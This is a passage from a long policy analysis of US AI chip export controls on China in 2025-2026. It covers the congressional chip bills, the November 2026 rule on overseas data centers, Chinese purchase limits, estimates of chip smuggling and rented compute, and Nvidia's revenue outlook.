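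An informal trade would be harder to detect. The administration might have held back other controls to maintain access to rare earths, and no fact sheet would list rules the administration never issued. China's leverage may matter most by discouraging new controls, though the November rule shows that it did not prevent all of them.

### Security rules with a price

The argument for using controls in bargaining is that China was already using rare earths as leverage. In 2025 American manufacturers needed magnets quickly, and building mines and refineries takes years. The administration could offer to lift software limits that had not existed a month earlier, rather than limits on the most advanced AI chips. By the same reasoning, it got China to suspend its October controls in exchange for the affiliates rule, which companies had hardly begun to follow.

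But the administration had presented these measures as security rules. If unlisted subsidiaries let dangerous companies evade the Entity List in September 2025, they could still do so in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out the agency's legal authority and the new date but does not argue that the risk had fallen. China could reasonably conclude that it can bargain for relief from some American security controls, and that more leverage will help it get relief from others.

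The United States also got less from the exchange than the White House had promised. China suspended its October rules but kept the April licensing system, which lets officials slow deliveries without announcing anything. That makes Chinese compliance difficult to measure, while American compliance is easier to check because changes to BIS rules are public. American officials were still asking for promised shipments a year after Busan.

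The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that the Biden and Trump administrations both treated advanced chips as something to withhold or trade, and overestimated how long they would remain a chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. Countries also benefit from using AI widely, which doesn't always require the largest models. Chatham House would add other controls, including limits on the computing power available for training and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, and would coordinate them with allies.

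If chips are becoming a weaker chokepoint, though, that is a reason to trade the controls soon, while China still wants them lifted. The evidence that chips are becoming a weaker chokepoint is also mixed. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Bloomfield and Gordon attribute part of China's progress in AI to American chips, including billions of dollars' worth that Chinese companies used through the cloud. Their account suggests that leaks in the controls helped China catch up, not that chips have become unimportant.

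Chatham House is more convincing about allies. The Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their chip industries partly around American rules, and they cannot tell whether Washington will keep a new restriction or trade it away. Adding more layers of control would not solve this problem unless the United States also committed to keeping them, since each new layer could also be traded away.

Bloomfield and Gordon propose pairing stricter controls with research tax credits for the companies that lose sales. The credits might weaken the lobbying against chip controls, but China could still withhold magnets. To remove that pressure, the United States would need enough rare-earth refining outside China to supply its own factories.

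## The return to tighter chip rules in late 2026

In autumn 2025 a group of senators tried to limit chip sales to China through the annual defense bill, which Congress had also used to control satellite exports in 1998 and to keep Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. They failed, and that December Trump allowed H200 sales. A year later the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and Congress was close to writing limits on chip sales into law.

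### From the Gain AI Act to three chip bills

The first attempt was the Gain AI Act, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defense bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final version. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the House passed the final bill by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025.

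Banks's office later argued that the administration had adopted the act's core principles in its January 2026 rule on the H200 (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). The rule's condition on American orders supports this claim, but BIS wrote that condition and can remove it.

The AI Overwatch Act was more ambitious, because it would let Congress review individual chip licenses. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to advance it in January 2026, the month the H200 rule took effect. Banks introduced a Senate version on 30 April with three Democrats and two Republicans as cosponsors. In July senators moved to add it to their defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A Chinese embassy spokesman said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to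 global supply chains*).

The House passed its own defense bill that month by 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). With a margin that small, the final version would probably need Democratic votes. That helped the chip bills, since Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren supported all three.

In September, Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the earlier success by lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not join the negotiations with China. She and other Senate Democrats held a news conference about the controls while Trump was meeting Xi in Washington (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). At that point the White House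 could still have gotten the provisions removed, as it had the year before.

### The Megaspeed affair

Nvidia's position in Congress weakened considerably in November because of its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned after admitting to an undisclosed relationship with her.

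American policymakers were also examining whether she had worked for the Chinese government. *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Trump said the FBI was investigating, that China denied any involvement, and that Nvidia's board had hired a former acting US attorney to lead its own review. Of these allegations, the most important for export controls is that chips reached China through a third country. The Biden administration had designed the AI Diffusion Rule partly to prevent this, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce the rule.

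By 29 November Huang had returned to Nvidia after Trump vouched for him, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. Federal investigators were still looking into whether companies had illegally rerouted chips, and Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms. Huang's access to the President had helped Nvidia win the H20 and H200 decisions and was evidently still of some use. But it now gave Nvidia's critics in Congress another reason to take these decisions away from the executive branch.

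They also criticized the officials who had approved the sales. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total is about three to four times the number of AI chips SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could finish in 2025, but deliveries may have been far lower than approvals. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license.

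Banks blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who he said had "defied President Trump's directive" not to sell high-end chips to China. Warren wanted Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to explain why they had not closed the loopholes. Banks did not mention that Trump himself had announced the H200 sales. But blaming Lutnick let Republicans support a tighter law without criticizing the President. Republican senators had been unable to avoid criticizing him when they fought the ZTE deal in 2018. Many Republicans signaled that month that they would back tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026).

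Huang first testified behind closed doors to two House committees. Hours later, a White House official said that Lutnick would also testify (CBS News, *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*, 2026). On 3 December, Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

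Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his prepared testimony, he admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat his earlier bill, and asked how Huang could now say he supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment, so it is unclear how far Nvidia had changed its position.

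The public seems to favor limits too. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing, 57% supported strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

### The rule on overseas data centers

On 16 November, days after Huang resigned, BIS filed the rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November. Most earlier chip rules had depended on where a chip was going and who was buying it, but this one also depends on who uses the chip over a network.

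The license requirement applies to AI chips above the performance thresholds and to computers containing them. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

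BIS defined "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H200s.

Suppose a data center in Malaysia has 5,000 H200s and wants to rent some of them to a company whose parent is in Shanghai. If it rents out 700, the total is 11,088,000 TPP and the new requirement doesn't apply. If it rents out 1,000, the total is 15,840,000, which is over the threshold. The operator can't avoid the requirement by renting out 400 chips at each of two sites if the sites share work and resources as a single system, because BIS would add the two together and get 12,672,000, which is also over the threshold.

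Morrison Foerster describes several features that make the rule hard to avoid. It covers changes in use, so a data center that bought its chips to serve local customers may need a license to start serving Chinese ones. It also has no minimum for American content, so it still covers a chip that has been built into a foreign-made system. The rules that let companies keep supplying Huawei in 2019 did have such a minimum.

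Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they keep serving the same customers without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims, which the law firm calls contestable, about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. It advised data-center operators to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

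The threshold is far below the size of the largest training clusters and far below what Commerce has allowed some companies to import. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, while a data center abroad would need a license to provide Tencent with 1,000 H200s. The policy can still be coherent, because both transactions now need a license and the government can attach conditions to each. But the rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS treats the applications. If BIS approved most of them, Chinese companies would have more paperwork but roughly the same computing power.

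### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the user is. Lutnick determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS made an exception for sales to buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without waiting for the license its Malaysian competitors need.

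BIS also made it harder for chip factories to overcome its January 2025 presumption that advanced processors from unapproved designers are controlled AI chips.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department had promised about 18 months earlier not to enforce. BIS restored the license requirements for China and dozens of other countries from before the Diffusion Rule, and kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The Trump administration has added five countries where it thinks diversion is most likely, instead of using a worldwide framework. This is simpler, but smugglers can move to a country that is not on the list, which BIS would then have to add.

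The provisions BIS removed included the control-list entry for the weights of the most advanced AI models. The government had also issued an order in June 2026 that applied export controls to the models of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. That order has ended as well.

Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend since October 2022 toward more controls, "albeit in fits and starts". BIS does cover more products, places and uses than it did then, but the trend holds less well for the chips themselves. The H200 is far more powerful than anything Nvidia could sell in China without a license in 2024, and BIS did not withdraw the easier licensing for the H200 in November.

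### What the three bills would do

One of the two main parts of the AI Overwatch Act would impose an 18-month ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. In practice, the ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Trump had already refused to allow those sales, so the ban would not make current policy stricter, but it would stop him from reversing that policy on his own.

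Less advanced chips such as the H200 would stay legal to sell, but Commerce would have to license each export individually. Before granting a license, it would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing restrictions on users, or help unauthorized parties use the chips remotely. Congress would then have 30 days to block the license, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, under language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

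Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The bill would not forbid any sale. It has the same purpose as the delivery checks on computers in the late 1990s, but would rely on technology instead of visits. In preparation, Nvidia announced on 30 November that customers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the processors for government audits.

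The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment made by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but lawmakers softened it during negotiations to allow servicing with American permission.

The United States has so far relied mostly on negotiation to get Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their equipment controls. A statutory deadline would make any American threat more believable, but it would leave American negotiators with less to offer.

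### Where the defense bill stands

On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing, Scott agreed to attach the three bills to the defense bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval the sponsors needed. On 5 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package.

The newest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It seems to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it refers to a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators write to explain a final agreement. Export controls do not appear in the titles of its nine divisions, but the chip provisions could be in the last, "Other Matters", or among the defense sections. The bill did not yet have a number, so none of the three chip bills was law.

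The sponsors chose the defense bill for the chip provisions because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The main risk was that negotiators would remove the provisions before the final votes, as they had removed the Gain AI Act. After Scott's approval and the hearing, that looked much less likely than it had in September.

### How hard each measure would be to undo

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who could loosen it | Time limits |
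|---|---|---|---|
| November rule on data centers | In force | BIS, by license or by a new rule | Public comments until 19 January 2027 |
| AI Overwatch ban on the most advanced chips | Bill | Congress | Ends after 18 months |
| AI Overwatch conditions on other chips | Bill | Commerce, by certifying each sale, unless Congress blocks it | 30 days for Congress to act |
| Chip Security tracking requirement | Bill | Congress, though Commerce would write the details | None reported |
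| MATCH restrictions on equipment | Bill | Congress, though officials could permit servicing | 150 days for allies to align |

The November rule would be the easiest to undo. BIS issued it without advance notice or prior comment, and could withdraw it the same way. BIS is now collecting comments, so companies can ask for a higher threshold or a narrower definition of linked sites. Commerce may not feel free to loosen the rule alone, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, but Trump could tell Commerce to do so.

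The trade truce with China expires on 10 January, and the deadline for existing data centers is five weeks later. The administration will therefore decide how strictly to apply the rule while it negotiates over rare earths. Quietly granting the licenses or giving data centers more time would be an easy concession. The scandal makes this riskier than it was in the summer of 2025, because the committees are now asking for documents and testimony about licenses.

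The AI Overwatch ban would be the hardest to lift while it lasted. Neither Banks's office nor Faisal describes a waiver, and without one Trump would need a new act of Congress to allow Blackwell sales. Congress limited him much less over Huawei, where Commerce could still grant licenses.

The rest of the act would leave the administration more discretion. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to approve H200 sales could probably certify that they met the conditions, since those depend on the department's own judgment. A similar duty to report to Congress did not stop presidents from raising the computer limits. The 30-day window would also be a weak check, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without sending the measure to the President, who can veto it. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, and Trump vetoed its attempts to stop sales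 to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019. The window would mostly force officials to defend individual licenses in public, which they have not had to do so far.

The Commerce Department would have a lot of influence over the Chip Security Act because it would decide how precise the tracking had to be. But companies that had built tracking into their products might keep it even if the requirement lapsed, much as weak export-grade encryption stayed in software for 15 years.

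Pressure against the MATCH Act is most likely to come from allied governments. Reagan could lift his pipeline sanctions without Congress when they damaged the alliance. If MATCH became law without a broad waiver, a president in the same position would have to persuade Congress to change it, and the quarrel with the Netherlands and Japan could last much longer.

Unlike the 1998 satellite statute, the AI Overwatch ban would expire automatically, after 18 months. If it became law in December 2026 and the clock started then, it would end in June 2028, while Trump was still in office. Congress could extend it in the next defense bill, but by then its members may be less angry with Nvidia, and companies will have had a year to argue that Blackwell chips are no longer the best.

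## How China, the chip companies and US allies have responded

In just over four years, the United States has cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's chips four times, most recently by restricting large-scale renting abroad. It also reopened sales twice, of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in December 2025. American officials expected this to bring Chinese customers back to Nvidia, but few had returned by late 2026, largely because the Chinese government would not let them.

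### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese companies bought the H20 eagerly while both governments allowed it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), by the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they had bought about 1.5 million of the chips by April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, values those purchases at almost $18 billion. After Washington allowed sales again that July, China restricted H20 imports and sales did not resume. Rhodium Group notes that China's 2024 energy-efficiency standards already technically barred data centers from installing the H20, though officials had not necessarily enforced them.

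China also resisted the H200. Seven months after President Trump allowed the sales, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other leading companies that they could buy some. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that the companies had asked for more than twice as many. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

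On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, although Washington had cleared each of them to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would not lose customers. It said they could ship them to Hong Kong (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026), but Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

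Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). That is less than 5% of the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies by May. The comparison is loose because the approvals include AMD's chips and companies rarely buy everything a license allows. But the gap is so large that Beijing was probably a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than Washington for most of 2026.

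### The odds of another cut-off

Even without Beijing's limits, a Chinese company would have had reason to hesitate before building its software around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, are mature and easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, but moving a large body of code from one to the other is slow and expensive. A cloud company in Shanghai choosing between the two therefore cares about whether it will still be able to buy Nvidia chips several years from now.

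Suppose a company puts the chance of a new American cut-off at 30% a year. Its chance of getting through five years without one is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one cut-off is about 83%. Allowing sales this year does little to change that figure, because the risk remains in the next four.

The 30% figure is only illustrative, but it isn't pessimistic, since Washington imposed a new cut-off every year from 2022 to 2026 except 2024. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers two paths for American policy, bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either. A buyer who agrees with that forecast has little reason to expect steadier rules.

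The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the buyer learns nothing about the next year from the last. If the buyer instead thinks American policy may have settled down, and gives even odds to a yearly risk of 10% or 50%, the average is still 30%, but the chance of five uninterrupted years rises to 31% (half of 0.9⁵ plus half of 0.5⁵). A few years without interruption would then be evidence for the lower figure, and dependence could slowly return. An act of Congress that fixed the terms of sale might have a similar effect.

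The choice also depends on how far ahead a buyer is planning. Nvidia chips keep working after a ban, so a startup that needs to release a model next year may care only about the 70% chance of getting through the year without one. Switching could also become easier, because Huawei has reportedly been working on software to run CUDA programs on its own chips. That would make it safer to buy Nvidia chips now, since a buyer could move to Huawei after a cut-off, but it would also make it easier to leave Nvidia even if no cut-off came.

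The chance of another ban justifies keeping a second supplier, but it is a weak reason to refuse Nvidia chips altogether. Consistent with this, Chinese companies asked for far more H200s than Beijing would permit. They benefit from better chips immediately, while the government worries more about how a future ban would affect the whole industry.

### Did the controls cause the drive for self-reliance?

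China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US controls on AI chips began. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, called for Chinese suppliers to replace foreign ones in many advanced industries. Critics of the controls say they pushed China into this effort. Rhodium Group, which is skeptical of reopening sales, partly agrees and says the 2022 rules "turbocharged" it.

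Before the controls, Chinese buyers were much less committed to domestic chips than government planners were. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 200,000 A100s between the chip's release in 2020 and the first AI chip rule in October 2022. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu were all designing AI chips by then, but most customers preferred Nvidia's. The controls gave these customers a commercial reason to want domestic chips, as the government had for years.

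Using 2022 as the dividing line also understates the effect of American policy. The ban on ZTE in 2018 and the restrictions on Huawei from 2019 had already shown Chinese companies that they could suddenly lose their suppliers, and Huawei was making phones without American chips by the end of 2019. Chinese companies' moves away from American technology before 2022 may therefore have been a response to these earlier controls.

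Electric cars and batteries are a better test, because Washington largely left those Chinese industries alone. The same 2015 plan covered electric vehicles, and Chinese makers came to dominate their home market even though no American ban had cut them off from the technology. This suggests that Beijing would have promoted Chinese AI chips even if Nvidia had been free to sell there. It does not show that Chinese cloud companies would have bought them, because Nvidia's lead in chips was much larger than foreign carmakers' lead in electric cars.

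The controls probably sped up the shift to domestic chips that China's government already wanted, by making reluctant customers willing to switch. They have also slowed it by limiting the memory and chipmaking machines that Huawei's suppliers can buy. Reopening sales of finished chips cannot easily reverse the first effect, because customers have learned from the bans and the government's aim hasn't changed.

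### How far Chinese chips have come

ChinaTalk, drawing partly on Epoch AI's data, counted the AI chips that Chinese companies had designed and sold by about the start of 2026. To compare different chips, it converted each to H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Chip or designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
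| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |

With smaller companies included, the total is about 904,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of it. The measure leaves out memory and software, and ChinaTalk cautions that nobody has thoroughly tested whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speed.

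These numbers seem too high given the American government's estimate that Huawei could make about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Part of the explanation is that Huawei had obtained processors from TSMC through other Chinese companies. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that estimates including these processors were 700,000 or more for the year. Huawei had also stockpiled foreign memory before the December 2024 controls. Its past sales are therefore a poor guide to how many chips it can make once those stocks run out.

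In September 2026 Huawei said that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters earlier than planned, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The new date is the first quarter of 2027, and Huawei claims roughly twice the performance of the previous generation, according to the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы (*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). Huawei had not expected to match the H200 until late 2027, so the administration's argument that the H200 keeps Chinese buyers away from Huawei may stop holding sooner than it assumed.

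Chinese designers are also taking over their home market. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese designers to reach 90%. Xu's claim is easy to believe, because Nvidia was legally selling almost nothing there. But a large market share doesn't guarantee enough chips to meet demand, and Chinese customers have looked elsewhere to make up the shortfall.

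### Stockpiling and smuggling

Each control that came late or left a gap gave Chinese companies time to stock up. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s in the year when those chips were legal to sell to China, and they later bought H20s. Chipmaking machines also remained useful after the rules tightened, because ASML and Tokyo Electron kept servicing the ones SMIC needed for advanced chips.

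Smuggling into China grew when the US banned sales of Nvidia's H20, because losing the legal chip made illegal ones more attractive. Smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during the ban, in the spring and summer of 2025, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. The most popular was Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip far better than the H20.

Nobody observes the total, so researchers estimate it from the cases that come to light. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI went further and made two estimates for the period up to the end of 2025:

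- One starts with chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scales up for smuggling that nobody detected.
- The other starts inside China, and multiplies the likely number of black-market sellers by the likely number of chips each one handled.

The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining them gave 660,000, roughly a third of the computing power in China, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

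The first estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess is that they detect one smuggled chip in four, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different. Two cases make up almost 90% of the detected total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the center of the Nvidia scandal.

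The Megaspeed evidence is disputed. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's detected total falls by about two-fifths. But Grunewald points to reports that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, some of which may be among Megaspeed's 136,000.

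Trade statistics offer an independent check on estimates of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). SemiAnalysis uses similar data to support the largest estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

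*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains part of SemiAnalysis's method. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server first, so a server shipped from Taiwan through Malaysia appears in China's figures as Taiwanese. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports with China. Ordinary servers, which are legal, account for some of the gap. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

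That is strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it does not account for 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion of servers needs a little over 100 megawatts, so $11 billion would need about 450 megawatts, less than a third of SemiAnalysis's total. The rest would have to come from earlier years, from private data, or from chips re-exported from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes is the largest source. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. A Blackwell can use that much by itself, before cooling and networking, so the true number of chips would be lower.

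*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia. According to financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

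Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair from Nvidia's point of view, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But they could provide a third of China's.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have probably obtained even more computing power by renting it. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up all the sources it could find.

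| Source of China's computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The total of about 2.8 million was roughly an eighth of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk analysis, which worked backward from what Chinese models need, reached nearly the same figure. This agreement makes the estimate more credible but does not confirm it, because the rental figure depends on guesses about how much capacity Chinese companies use in each foreign data center.

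Renting chips was generally legal before November 2026, provided their ultimate owner was not Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logically inconsistent to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same buyer use it over a network. It also warned that restricting only foreign data centers would push Chinese companies toward American ones. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), China was on course to own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, so renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise its total by more than 60%.

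Chinese companies seem able to train large models on rented chips in distant data centers. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center, but training involves heavy traffic between chips in the same building and much less between the building and the engineers. Chinese developers' own forecasts also suggest that they rely on rented chips for training.

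Moonshot, a Chinese developer, normally releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, though the new rule does not impose a complete cut-off. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

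The rule is only one cause of the delays. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and this had already delayed Z.AI's model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two pressures as arriving together. Z.AI responded by improving an older model with 750 billion parameters, and claims it now matches models three or four times as large. If that is accurate, better design can make up for some of the lost computing power.

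Renting let Chinese companies use the best chips without importing them, but rented chips are the part of China's supply most exposed to a change in American rules. A company that owns an H20 can keep using it after a ban, while one that rents chips may have to leave by the February 2027 deadline for existing data centers.

### Nvidia writes China out of its forecast

Nvidia is growing quickly without China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers (NVIDIA (2026)). It forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). China accounted for 13% of its revenue in 2024.

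The instability cost Nvidia money in ways a permanent ban would not have. The US government banned each of the three chips Nvidia had redesigned for China within about a year and a half of its release, and the H20 ban alone led to a write-off of billions of dollars. Chipmakers must commit to buying parts long before they sell the chips. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, so a wrong guess about a country's rules is now riskier. If Nvidia leaves China out of its sales forecasts, it loses little from a new ban and can still gain from a new license.

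Nvidia has become more cautious with other customers since its chief executive's temporary departure. According to Nanos and colleagues, it reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the November rule, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. The halt and the tracking software Nvidia now requires of cloud companies abroad go beyond the rule, which requires a license for the shipments but does not ban them. Nvidia seems to be preparing for stricter enforcement, and a credible control changes companies' behavior in this way before anyone is punished.

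*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, found that the US government had still not decided what end state it wanted the controls to achieve or how it would measure success. This makes planning harder for companies, because they cannot tell whether a reversal is a lasting change of aim or a temporary concession.

### The pressure on allies and data-center hosts

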